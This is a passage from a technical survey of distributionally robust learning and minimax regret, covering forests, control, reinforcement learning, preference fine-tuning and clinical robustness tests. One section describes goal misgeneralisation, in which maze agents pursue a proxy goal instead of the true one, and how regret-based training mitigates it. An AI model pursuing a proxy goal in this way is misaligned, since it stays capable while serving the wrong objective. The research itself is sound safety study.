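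If every leaf in the forests contains a single record, each leaf's value already fits its record perfectly, and recalculating the values changes nothing. Freni and colleagues found that the advantage over an ordinary forest shrank as they allowed smaller leaves, much as group DRO's advantage shrinks when a network reaches zero loss on every example.

Their real data were house values in 20,640 California neighbourhoods from the 1990 census. They divided the 25 largest counties into five folds of neighbouring counties, trained on 20 counties at a time, and recorded the largest squared error among the other five. They trained three versions of the minimax forest, one each for worst-case risk, excess risk and "negative reward", which is the squared error minus the error from always predicting zero.

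| Held-out fold | Ordinary forest | Worst-case risk | Excess risk | Negative reward | Neural group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1.269 | 1.180 | 1.452 | 2.295 | 1.351 |
| II | 0.525 | 0.653 | 0.403 | 0.485 | 0.919 |
| III | 0.765 | 0.586 | 0.946 | 1.683 | 1.005 |
| IV | 0.785 | 0.758 | 0.839 | 1.004 | 1.366 |
| V | 0.508 | 0.490 | 0.546 | 1.063 | 0.768 |

The worst-case-risk forest performed better than the ordinary one in four folds, significantly so in three. It also performed better in 126 of 200 random choices of five held-out counties. The advantage is real but modest, and it was measured on counties that the guarantee for mixtures does not necessarily cover.

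The result was reversed in Fold II, where counties are comparatively easy to predict. Freni and colleagues suggest that such counties have little influence on a maximum over risks. The excess-risk forest had the lowest error in this fold, as expected of a criterion that allows for differences in difficulty, but it did worse than the ordinary forest in the other four. The negative-reward forest tended to pull predictions towards zero.

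The table reports each version's largest squared error, which only the worst-case-risk forest was trained to minimise, so it can't show which version would have the smallest excess risk in a new county. The simulations don't settle this either, because the main ones used noise with the same variance in every environment, and minimising worst-case risk then has the same solution in principle as minimising excess risk.

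### Five failures and their remedies

| Failure | Visible sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| One noisy or mislabelled group takes all the weight | The group's weight approaches 1 and its loss stops falling, while losses in other groups rise | Check the labels, subtract the best attainable risk, or limit the weights |
| The model memorises a tiny group | Training accuracy in the group is near 100% and validation accuracy is far lower | Use a stronger penalty, earlier stopping, a size adjustment or group subsampling |
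| Average accuracy falls with no worst-group gain | A tuned ERM model does better on average and as well on the worst group | Redefine the groups, or keep the ERM model |
| Group labels are missing | The developer can calculate only average accuracy | Label the validation set first, and balance the classes in training |
| The developer selects the model on the wrong validation measure | Another checkpoint or setting had much better worst-group validation accuracy | Select on worst-group accuracy, with enough validation examples in each group |

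Subtracting the best attainable risk keeps one noisy group from dominating, the problem Zhang and colleagues warn about, but only if the estimate of that risk is sound. A reference network that has memorised the noisy labels has a training loss of zero, which leaves nothing to subtract. If 30% of a group's yes-or-no labels are wrong at random, a perfect model also appears to have a 30% error rate on that group in validation, and only a check of the records can show that the errors are in the labels. Hu and colleagues limit the damage by keeping the group weights within a divergence ball, so no single group can take all the weight if the radius is small.

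When a model memorises a group's training examples, subsampling is the remedy that needs the least tuning. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak penalties and no early stopping, average worst-group accuracy fell by 10.3 points for group DRO and 12 for group reweighting, but only 1.5 for subsampling.

On Satimage, group weights raised the average error from 25.2% to 32.2% without changing the worst-case error. In a simplified version of the task with finer groups, the same method lowered the worst-case error from 62.1% to 50.5% but raised the average error from 36.4% to 40.7%. Because the task also changed, the finer groups may not explain all of the improvement.

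When the training data have no group labels, balancing the classes is an easy first step. In experiments by Idrissi and colleagues, it raised average worst-group accuracy from 73.5% to 76.2%. Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to examples that a first model got wrong, reached 74.1%. Developers can also try to find groups automatically, but Delzer and Bender found that one tool, which clusters explanations of the network's decisions, performed poorly with complex features and severe imbalance.

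All of these methods still relied on group labels for validation. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) notes the same about the methods it compares, some of which need no group labels in training. When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average validation accuracy rather than worst-group accuracy, group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 80.5% to 65.6%. ERM selected by worst-group accuracy reached 73.5%, so a developer who can add group labels to only one set of data should usually label the validation set.

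The validation set also has to contain enough of the rare group. Sagawa and colleagues gave Waterbirds a validation set in which each type of bird appeared equally often on both backgrounds, and warned that a skewed one would make tuning noisier. If it had matched the training data's proportions, it would have contained about 14 waterbirds on land. An accuracy of 85% measured on 14 images has a standard error of almost 10 points, which is larger than the gap of less than 7 points between the best and worst of the seven methods that Idrissi and colleagues tested on Waterbirds.

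## Uses in control, reinforcement learning and language models

So far, the model has made a prediction and someone else has acted on it. A controller that steadies a drone, or an agent that explores a maze, acts many times, and each action changes the situation it faces next. The three criteria still apply, but to the total loss or reward over the whole sequence. The difference and the ratio need a benchmark, and here the designer has to decide how much information about the future to give it.

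### Control against a benchmark that knows the future

Suppose a drone must hover at a fixed point in gusty wind. Its cost is the squared distance from that point plus the squared effort of its motors, summed over time. A real controller can respond only to gusts that have already arrived. Regret-optimal control minimises the largest possible difference between the real controller's cost and that of a clairvoyant controller that knows every gust from the start.

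An invented one-step version shows the effect. The controller applies a push u, then a gust w arrives, and the cost is (u + w)² + u². A clairvoyant would choose u = −w/2 and pay w²/2. Subtracting this leaves a regret of

2(u + w/2)²,

which is twice the squared gap between the actual push and the clairvoyant's. If the gust can be anything from 0 to 2, the criteria give:

| Criterion | Push u | Cost in still air (clairvoyant: 0) | Cost in the strongest gust (clairvoyant: 2) |
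|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case cost | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Difference | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Ratio | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Minimising the worst-case loss prepares the drone fully for the strongest gust, but results in a loss of 2 even in still air. Minimising the worst-case difference between the drone's loss and the clairvoyant's raises the worst-case loss to 2.5 and cuts the loss in still air to 0.5. Minimising the worst-case ratio of the two losses means the drone can't push at all, because the clairvoyant's loss in still air is zero and any push would make the ratio infinite.

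Over many steps, matrices replace these numbers, but the regret is still a quadratic function of the gap between the two controllers' actions. *Competitive Control* (2021) searches over a bound γ on the ratio, as Eldar and Merhav did. *Optimal Competitive-Ratio Control* (Sabag, Lale and Hassibi, 2022) removes the need for this search by showing that the smallest achievable ratio is the largest eigenvalue of a simple matrix.

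These methods guard against individual sequences of gusts. Al Taha and Bitar (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal Control Under Moment-Based Ambiguity Sets*, take the worst case over distributions of gusts instead, and minimise the largest expected regret. Their benchmark is still the clairvoyant, which is a stricter standard than R*(P), the best attainable risk for someone who knows only the distribution. If the gust in the one-step example has mean μ and variance σ², the expected regret is

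2(u + μ/2)² + σ²/2.

No controller that acts before the gust arrives can remove the σ²/2, so a highly variable wind can still dominate the maximum, much as the noisy distribution did in the constant-guess example. Subtracting a clairvoyant benchmark's loss would change nothing in that example, because a guesser who knew each number would have no loss. Al Taha and Bitar also report "ex-ante regret", the excess over the best ordinary controller that knows the distribution. This corresponds to the excess risk used so far.

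Because the regret is quadratic, its expected value depends only on the mean and covariance of the disturbances. Al Taha and Bitar let both vary around estimated values and leave the rest of the distribution unrestricted. The best controller of the type they consider then combines a fixed plan, equal to the clairvoyant's average action under the estimated mean, with a feedback rule that corrects for deviations from that mean. The amount of uncertainty affects only the feedback rule, which minimises the sum of the expected regret under the estimates and two penalties, one for errors in the mean and one for errors in the covariance. The penalty for the mean is proportional to the largest regret that a disturbance of unit size can cause.

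They tested the method on a simulated object with a position and a velocity, over ten steps. In each of 200 trials they estimated the covariance from 23 sequences of disturbances, and they repeated the trials for different correlations between successive disturbances. When successive disturbances were independent, one version of their controller matched the expected cost of the best ordinary controller designed using the true distribution. This case favored that version, because with a very large radius it becomes the standard linear-quadratic regulator, which is optimal for independent disturbances.

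Strongly correlated disturbances, which push the object repeatedly in the same direction, produced the highest costs. Within a narrow band of these correlations, a controller that minimised worst-case cost over a Wasserstein ball had the lowest expected cost. Outside that band, the regret-minimising controllers did substantially better. The drone table shows the same trade-off. Whether regret minimisation is worthwhile depends on whether the system can tolerate the extra cost in its hardest conditions.

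In the comparison, each method used the radius that worked best for the true distribution, which a designer wouldn't know. When the radius was too large, the controller that minimised worst-case cost did worse than one that ignored the uncertainty.

Yan and Scherer (2025), in *Distributional Robustness in Output Feedback Regret-Optimal Control*, extended the approach to controllers that see only noisy measurements, using a Wasserstein ball of order 2. They wrote the problem as a semidefinite programme and eliminated variables that they could reconstruct afterwards. For a mass on a spring over five steps, removing these variables cut the computing time from 0.90 to 0.43 seconds and left the worst-case regret almost unchanged. They did not compare the controller's performance with that of other designs. *Regret-Optimal Linear-Quadratic Control under Distributional Drift* (2026) applies the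 minimax-regret objective to disturbances whose distribution drifts over time.

### Letting an adversary choose the training levels

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to increase its return, the total reward with later rewards counted slightly less. Developers often train it in a simulator that generates many versions of a task, called levels. The usual method, domain randomisation, draws levels from a fixed distribution and maximises the average return, so it is the counterpart of ERM.

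If a developer tries to make an agent robust by having an adversary pick the levels with the lowest return, the adversary may pick impossible levels, from which the agent can't learn. For example, if walls surround the cheese that a simulated mouse is supposed to find, every policy has a return of zero, so the adversary will pick that level whenever it can.

Dennis and colleagues proposed in 2020 that the adversary should maximise regret instead, which for a policy π in a level θ is

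G(π, θ) = the best return any policy can achieve in θ − the return of π in θ.

An impossible level has zero regret, because even the best policy fails there. The adversary therefore favours solvable levels that the agent handles badly.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested both adversaries in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. For most training distributions in a maze task, about 80% of the levels stored when training with the return-minimising adversary were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of levels from the ordinary generator. Agents trained with this adversary performed badly even on ordinary levels.

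### The mouse, the cheese and the corner

Their main subject was goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. Suppose the cheese is in the top-left corner in nearly every training maze. In those mazes, an agent that has learned to go to the corner does as well as one that has learned to go to the cheese. Going to the corner is a proxy goal, and it leads to different behaviour from the true goal only when the cheese is somewhere else.

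A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best true return by more than a constant C. A share α of the training levels are distinguishing, as are a larger share β of the levels the agent meets in use. The dangerous case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

Their first theorem is that training on average return permits goal misgeneralisation whenever α is no larger than ε, the amount by which training may fall short of the best average return. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, ε is 0.02 and 1% of training levels are distinguishing. A policy that always pursues the proxy goal is optimal on 99% of the levels and loses at most 1 on each of the others, so its average return is within 0.01 of the best and training may accept it. The same policy can lose more than 0.8 on average if every level in deployment is distinguishing and C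 is 0.8.

The second theorem rules out this failure for any policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret. The agent can see which level it is in, so some policy is optimal in every level and has a worst-case regret of zero. Any policy within 0.02 of that has a regret of at most 0.02 in each level, and therefore on any mix of levels, whatever α and β are.

Using the same ε in both theorems makes minimax regret look somewhat better than it is, because coming within 0.02 of the best return in every level is much harder than doing so on average. If training only reduces worst-case regret to 0.3, the guarantee is only 0.3. If the adversary fails to find the worst level, the bound weakens further, in proportion to the gap in regret between that level and the one it found.

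The setting must also meet three conditions. The simulator must be able to produce distinguishing levels, although the developer needn't know the proxy goal. The reward must be correct in those levels. The agent must be able to see the level. If two levels look the same but require opposite actions, no policy has zero regret in both, and the benchmark again uses information the agent cannot have. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker bound for that case, which adds the gap between the lowest achievable worst-case regret and the lowest achievable regret in the conditions of use.

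For the experiments, they built three tasks in mazes of 13 by 13 squares:

| Task | True goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese away from the corner |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish apart |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests, using one key for each | Collect keys as well | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 keys and 10 chests |

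They varied α from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested the agents on levels from the distinguishing generator. Domain randomisation needed about 10% distinguishing levels to learn the true goal in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. Below those shares, the agents still did well on ordinary levels but pursued the proxy goal on distinguishing ones, so they had not failed to learn altogether.

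The researchers compared this with two regret-based methods. Prioritised level replay samples levels from the generator, estimates the agent's regret in each and trains on levels drawn from a store of the 4,096 with the highest regret. ACCEL also adds altered copies of stored levels, for instance by moving a wall. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method learned the true goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some needed fewer. In all three tasks, ACCEL with an exact calculation of regret was robust at every positive share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

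Longer training did not make domain randomisation a substitute for regret-based methods. In Cheese on a Dish, domain randomisation gradually recovered after 200 million steps when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing. At lower shares, it performed worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million. The regret-based methods took about twice as much computing time for the same number of steps, a small increase compared with that much extra training.

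The size of the advantage depends on how prominent the proxy goal is in the agent's input. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers encoded the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once. When they encoded each once, all the methods, including domain randomisation, were somewhat robust even at small shares.

### Where minimax regret failed

The adversary can only use levels that it finds. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so at α = 0 it had none to copy. When edits could move the cheese anywhere, ACCEL learned the true goal even at α = 0. The allowed edits in effect define the uncertainty set, and a developer who doesn't suspect the proxy goal might leave out the edit that would expose it.

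Estimating regret was a bigger problem. The exact calculation needs the best possible return in each level. In a maze with one piece of cheese, a shortest-path algorithm can supply it, but Keys and Chests already required the comparison of 21,600 possible orders of collection per level. For realistic tasks no such calculation exists. The practical alternative is

estimated regret = the best return the agent has ever had in this level − its current average return there.

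The mazes contain no randomness, so the best return so far can underestimate the best possible return but never overestimate it. If the agent has never reached the cheese in a solvable level, that level's estimated regret is zero, the same as for an unsolvable level. In supervised learning, a badly trained reference model causes the same problem by making a hospital's excess risk look small.

In Keys and Chests the error changed the result. Distinguishing levels there have few chests, so the agent rarely earned a high return in them by luck, and the estimate was too low for those levels. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than domain randomisation. It also did worse than level replay, apparently because it made more copies of the wrong levels. Even in Cheese in the Corner, some trained agents handled certain cheese positions badly. A developer who can't calculate regret exactly should therefore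 check whether the stored levels contain the cases of concern before relying on the method.

### Excess loss in language modelling

Some kinds of text are harder to predict than others, so even the best language model has a higher loss on them. Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, dealt with this by subtracting a simple reference model's loss on each topic from the language model's loss and minimising the average difference over the worst topics. They trained on a mixture of news and Yelp reviews and tested on reviews alone. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word, was 5.5 points lower than with ordinary training.

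Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) used excess loss in *DoReMi* to set the mix of training data for a larger model. They trained a reference model with 280 million parameters on the Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources. They then trained a second model of the same size with group DRO on its excess loss over the reference, and recorded the average weight each source received. They used those weights as the data proportions for a model with 8 billion parameters, which they trained in the ordinary way. Its average accuracy on a set of tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher than that of a model trained on the Pile's default mixture, and it reached that model's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps.

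The large model has no minimax guarantee because it takes only the source weights from the small model. As argued earlier for shared references, a fully trained reference of the same size would already be a minimax solution. The weights therefore probably reflect which sources the small model was still learning from more than any final worst case. DoReMi is better evidence that excess loss helps select data than that it protects against distribution shift.

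### Robust preference training

Developers fine-tune language models on pairs of answers in which a person or a scoring model has marked one as better. Preferences differ between users, and averaging can hide those differences. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) gives a small proof. Suppose a change in policy raises the reward by Δ for most preferences and lowers it by Δ for a rare, difficult kind that makes up a share ε of the total. The average reward rises by (1 − 2ε)Δ, so with ε = 5% the change counts as a gain of 0.9Δ when training on the average. Under the paper's worst-case objective, the same change counts as a loss of Δ.

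Recent work on this problem mostly modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common fine-tuning method. For each pair of preferred and rejected answers, DPO calculates a margin m, which is large when fine-tuning has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. It minimises the average of log(1 + e^(−m)) over these pairs.

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, minimise the worst-case loss over three kinds of change at once:

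- the shares of different groups can move away from their training values by a limited amount;
- the numerical representation of each prompt can shift slightly, as in adversarial training;
- a share ρ of the preference labels in each group can be wrong.

The wrong labels have a simple effect. Flipping a label replaces m by −m, which raises the loss by exactly m. When m is positive, the worst-case loss is therefore

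log(1 + e^(−m)) + ρm.

In ordinary DPO, a larger margin always lowers the loss. Here the best margin is log((1 − ρ)/ρ), where the model's confidence that the preferred answer is better matches the assumed quality of the labels. For ρ = 5%, that margin is 2.9 and the confidence is 95%.

Jian and Yang tested the method on preferences between texts that express different emotions. The table shows how accurately Qwen2.5, a model with 0.5 billion parameters, picked the preferred answer. In the "group shift" test only the mix of groups changed, and in the "all shifts" test the prompts and preferences changed as well.

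| Training | Group shift: average | Group shift: worst group | All shifts: average | All shifts: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 81.8% | 76.2% | 82.6% | 76.4% |
| Robust to groups only | 83.0% | 76.8% | 82.1% | 76.1% |
| Robust to preferences only | 82.8% | 78.0% | 83.2% | 76.1% |
| Robust to prompts only | 82.8% | 80.4% | 84.4% | 79.7% |
| All three | 84.6% | 81.7% | 85.3% | 79.9% |

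The full method gained 3.5 to 5.5 points in the worst group, mostly from perturbing the prompts. This was true even when only the mix of groups changed, which suggests that the perturbations mainly reduced overfitting in general. Reweighting the groups alone, which amounts to an earlier method called group robust preference optimisation, hardly helped. The six groups were clusters that an algorithm had found in the texts, and they may have been only weakly related to differences in preferences. As with the X-ray classifiers, group DRO can help little when the groups don't capture the relevant difference.

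Jian and Yang also fine-tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and ran six standard tests. On IFEval, which measures how exactly a model follows instructions, their method's best setting beat DPO by about 2 points for the smallest model and 4 for the other two. On the other five tests, its best settings were within about 1.5 points of DPO. When they deliberately corrupted the training labels, a method designed for random errors did best against random flips, while their own did best when an attacker had flipped many of the clearest preferences.

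In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) minimise the worst-case loss over a ball around the whole distribution of preference data, without dividing the shift into kinds. Their Wasserstein version adds a penalty on how quickly the loss changes with the data. Their Kullback–Leibler version gives each pair a weight proportional to exp(loss/τ). With τ = 0.1, a pair whose loss is 0.1 above another's gets 2.7 times the weight.

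In one test, GPT-2 was trained on preferences that mostly rewarded texts expressing fear, and the test preferences were then moved towards anger. DPO did best near the training mixture but got much worse as the preferences moved, while both robust versions of DPO stayed stable.

Their results on larger models look more dramatic. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the Kullback–Leibler version raised the IFEval score from 62% to as much as 75% and the score on a mathematics test from 3% to as much as 24%, while the score on a multistep reasoning test fell from 44% to 36% or lower. But in Jian and Yang's experiments, ordinary DPO on the same model scored 75.4% on IFEval and 19.5% on mathematics. The training data and settings differed, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but much of the reported gain may come from a weak baseline, as it did with image classifiers.

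The Wasserstein version also gave mixed results when Jian and Yang tested it under five conditions, measuring average and worst-group scores in each. It beat DPO on nine of the ten measures with the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model but lost on nine of ten with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. A setting that helps one model may therefore not help another, and neither paper tests models with more than 8 billion parameters.

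The theoretical guarantees are also weaker than for ordinary fine-tuning. For a simplified class of models, Xu and colleagues prove that the error in the robust model's parameters shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4) with n preference pairs. The corresponding rate for DPO is n^(−1/2), so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data for the robust model, compared with 4 times for DPO. They leave open whether a better analysis could close the gap.

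Neither paper subtracts the lowest attainable loss from each group's loss, which matters for preference data. If members of one group agree on the better answer 90% of the time, the group's lowest attainable DPO loss is 0.33. If members of another group agree only 60% of the time, it is 0.67. Minimising the worst-case loss then concentrates training on the second group, whose loss can be reduced least.

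The ratio is a poor remedy if the developer works with rewards instead of losses. Comparisons between answers determine only differences in reward, so the zero point is arbitrary, and the ratio changes with it. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by using regret, which doesn't depend on the zero point, but it uses regret to model preferences and not as a worst case over distributions. For group-robust DPO, the more direct remedy would be to subtract a reference loss for each group, as Oren and colleagues did for each topic.

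## Testing how large a margin a trained model has

The experiments so far compared training methods. A hospital buying a finished model, or a regulator reviewing one, has to decide whether that particular model is safe enough where doctors will use it. The training objective doesn't tell them, because a model trained to minimise worst-case loss may still have a high worst-case loss, and a model trained with ERM may have a low one.

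### Three claims about a finished model

A developer can claim that a model's risk stays below some limit on every distribution in the uncertainty set, or that its excess risk does, or that its risk ratio does. These claims can give very different pictures of the same model:

| Best attainable risk | Model's risk | Excess risk | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 1.10 |
| 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 1.06 |
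| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 3.00 |

If risk is an error rate, the first model is wrong more than half the time but meets a ratio limit of 1.1, while the last model is wrong 3% of the time and far exceeds that limit. All three models would meet an excess-risk limit of 0.05. Where errors do harm, a relative guarantee therefore also needs an absolute cap on risk.

An absolute cap has the opposite weakness, because there may be no model that meets it, as with the 15% limit on the disease test. A cap of 0.10 rules out every model in the second model's class, since the best of them has a risk of 0.16. Knowing the best attainable risk lets the hospital see this and helps it choose a remedy. Retraining can lower the second model's risk by at most 0.01, so the hospital needs more informative tests or must avoid using the model for these patients. Retraining could remove two thirds of the last model's risk.

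A tester can check an absolute claim from the model's own losses. A relative claim also depends on R*, the lowest attainable loss, and estimates of R* from reference models tend to be too high. Finding a much better model refutes a claimed limit on how far the model's loss exceeds R*, but failing to find one doesn't confirm the limit. To confirm it, the tester needs a lower bound on R*. Patients with identical findings but different diagnoses can provide one, since any model must get some of them wrong. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), a large study of clinical models, found that it was hard even to define the worst case because attainable performance differed between patient groups.

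### The worst subpopulation of a chosen size

If the tester has a list of groups, the simplest test is to measure the risk in each one. With many groups, some will look bad by chance. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compares each group with all other patients and applies a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of comparisons. With 20 groups and a 5% rate, a difference counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.0025.

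The patients a model serves worst may share a combination of traits that nobody has listed. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) therefore considers every subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the test population. The tester chooses the attributes Z that can define a subpopulation, such as age and type of scan. If μ(Z) is the model's expected loss on patients with attributes Z, the worst-case risk is the average of μ(Z) over the share α of patients for whom it is highest. This is the earlier formula for shifts in the inputs alone, with B = 1/α and Z in place of the full findings.

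The procedure needs test records that the model has never seen:

1. Split the records into two halves.
2. On the first half, train a second model to predict the first model's loss from Z.
3. On the second half, select the share α of patients with the highest predicted loss, and average their actual losses.
4. Swap the halves, repeat, and average the two results.

(Li and colleagues write step 3 as the average predicted loss plus a correction for prediction errors, which comes to the same thing when the selected share is exactly α.) In large samples, a 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96σ/√n, where

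σ² = (1/α²) × [variance of max(μ(Z) − q, 0) + variance of S(L − μ(Z))].

Here q is the cut-off in expected loss, L is the actual loss, and S is 1 for selected patients and 0 for others. Because of the factor 1/α², testing small subpopulations takes a lot of data.

The tester can set α, like the limit B, from the smallest group that needs protection. In a data set of 4,788 patients taking the blood thinner warfarin, the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over made up 5% of the total. At α = 5%, all four dosage models that Li and colleagues tested had losses far above average, up to six times as high. Even at this α, linear regression did about as well as the more complex models. The tester can instead fix the highest acceptable risk and look for α*, the smallest subpopulation size at which the worst case is still acceptable. A small α* is good because it means the model fails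 only on small groups.

### A worked example

Suppose a hospital tests an appendicitis model on 2,000 children and allows an error rate of at most 20%. The only two attributes that matter are the child's age and whether the ultrasound image was clear.

| Kind of patient | Share | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Young child, unclear image | 5% | 40% |
| Older child, unclear image | 10% | 25% |
| Young child, clear image | 25% | 12% |
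| Older child, clear image | 60% | 5% |

The average error rate is 10.5%, well within the limit. For α = 20%, the worst subpopulation consists of all children with unclear images plus 5% of the total from the third row:

(5 × 40% + 10 × 25% + 5 × 12%)/20 = 25.5%.

The same calculation for other sizes, with the interval from the formula for σ², gives:

| Size of subpopulation | Worst-case error rate | 95% interval |
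|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10.5% | 9.2% to 11.8% |
| 50% | 16.0% | 13.7% to 18.3% |
| 20% | 25.5% | 21.1% to 29.9% |
| 10% | 32.5% | 25.9% to 39.1% |

The worst-case error rate crosses 20% at α* = 34%. The ends of its confidence interval cross 20% at 22% and 44%, so the 95% interval for α* is 22% to 44%. The hospital can therefore be fairly confident that the limit holds for every subpopulation defined by these two attributes that makes up at least 44% of the population, but not yet for one that makes up only 34%.

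### The smallest shift that causes harm

Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, also start from a harm threshold, but they measure the shift by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the test data. They argue that engineers find it easier to say how much loss is tolerable than how large a shift to expect. For a threshold y, the smallest harmful shift has a divergence of

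I(y) = max over λ of λy − log E[exp(λμ(Z))],

and it multiplies the share of each kind of patient by a factor proportional to exp(λμ(Z)). The tester only has to search over the single number λ.

In the example, λ is about 6.7 and I(20%) is 0.36. The shift raises the share of young children with unclear images from 5% to 27%, and the share of older children with unclear images from 10% to 20%. By comparison, the change in the share of sick children between Regensburg and Düsseldorf has a divergence of 0.08 when measured in the same direction. A large-sample approximation gives a 95% interval for I(20%) of roughly 0.16 to 0.56, which is wide mainly because only 100 of the 2,000 test patients were of the hardest kind.

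This shift counts each of the hardest patients 5.4 times as heavily as before. The test with α = 34% allows a factor of at most 1/0.34, or about 2.9, so it excludes the shift. The model could therefore have a 20% error rate at a hospital with this mix of patients without contradicting the result for subpopulations. Testers should report both the single number and the shift, which doctors can compare with their own patients.

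Estimating I(y) can take much more data when losses have no upper limit. Namkoong and colleagues prove that for losses with an average of 1 and a tail like that of an exponential distribution, the error shrinks like 1/√n at a threshold of 2 but only like n^(−1/4) at a threshold of 4, apart from logarithmic factors. No estimator can avoid this slowdown. Error rates don't have the problem because they never exceed 1.

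Both tests only reweight the cases in the test data. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) lets the inputs change as well. The tester sets one penalty for altering a patient's findings and another for altering the patient's weight in the test data, then looks for the combination of changes with the smallest total penalty that pushes the risk past the threshold. When the loss is 0 or 1, the method either leaves a patient's findings alone or changes them just enough to cause an error. This covers measurement errors and a new mix of patients together, but the result depends on the two penalties.

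### Auditing one case at a time

When experts have to judge every answer, a tester may be able to check only a few dozen cases and will want to focus on suspected weaknesses. Ordinary p-values become invalid if the tester chooses cases along the way and stops when the result looks convincing. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, replace them with a running bet. Suppose the required accuracy is 83% and the tester bets that the model's accuracy is only 63% in some group. Each wrong answer multiplies the stake by 0.37/0.17 = 2.2, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.63/0.83 = 0.76. The tester rejects the model if the stake reaches twenty times its starting value, which would happen if the first four answers were wrong. If every sufficiently large group meets the requirement, the chance that the stake ever reaches that level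 is at most 5%, whichever groups the tester picks and whenever the test stops.

One study used an automated tester on a language-model system that extracts social information from clinical notes, such as whether a patient has stable housing. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. The tester was not given the categories, but it learned to concentrate on the ones with low agreement.

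Passing a robustness test is weaker evidence than failing one. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, testers with a fixed sampling plan often passed models that had a weakness, because the plan rarely found it. A pass is evidence that the whole model is robust only if the tester would eventually have found any weakness.

### Do the tests predict performance elsewhere?

In *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020) compared a worst-case estimate of a sepsis model's accuracy with its actual accuracy at a second hospital. Their method lets some variables shift while the distribution of others stays fixed. They kept patients' demographics and disease status fixed and varied how often doctors ordered a laboratory test. Doctors ordered it for 11% of patients at the first hospital and 23% at the second. In the first hospital's data, the ordering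 rate reached 23% in the worst 39% of cases. The model's accuracy at the second hospital was about the same as the estimate for those cases, and well within the 95% interval. This is encouraging, but it comes from only one pair of hospitals, in the same network and with similar patients. A worst-case estimate is also only a lower limit on accuracy, so it won't necessarily be this close to the actual accuracy in other cases.

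Li and colleagues say this estimator contains an error, because it sets the cut-off q using separate data and doesn't correct for mistakes in q. The practical effect may be small, because the true cut-off minimises the formula, so a slightly wrong one changes the result very little.

Their own evidence comes from satellite images that a model must sort into 62 types of land use. They tested four models on images from before 2014 and then looked at later ones.

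| Model | Earlier images: accuracy | Earlier images: average loss | 2016–2018: accuracy | 2016–2018, Africa: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-based | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 38% |
| DenseNet, ERM | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 33% |
| DenseNet, invariant risk | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 31% |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 31% |

The third model had the lowest average loss on the earlier images, but the CLIP-based model had the lowest worst-case loss over subpopulations and performed best on the later images. Two further comparisons with other networks gave the same result, but a CLIP-based model was again the best in both, and earlier work had already found such models unusually robust. The experiments therefore show that the test can identify a robust model that average loss misses, but not how often it would.

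### What these tests miss

A test on one data set can't cover situations missing from that data. Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that records from an emergency department don't show how a model will do in intensive care, where different events occur. Even a tiny shift can matter if it adds rare disasters. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) constructs two distributions of losses that differ in only two cases per million. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them can be below 0.00004, and the average loss hardly changes, but the loss exceeded in one case per million rises from 13.8 to at least 23.8.

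The loss may also fail to measure harm. The sepsis study measured accuracy, and only 2.1% of the patients had sepsis. A model that never diagnosed sepsis would be 97.9% accurate under any shift that left disease status fixed, but it would miss every patient who had it. Varshney and Alemzadeh note that the harm from an error can depend on both the patient and the prediction, so a realistic loss may need the patient's findings as an input.

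Finally, all these limits apply to expected loss, which a hospital with few patients can exceed by chance. For the appendicitis model in the worked example, with its expected error rate of 10.5%, the chances are:

| Patients | Chance that at least 20% of diagnoses are wrong | Upper bound exp(−0.039m) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28% | 68% |
| 50 | 3.3% | 14% |
| 100 | 0.35% | 2% |

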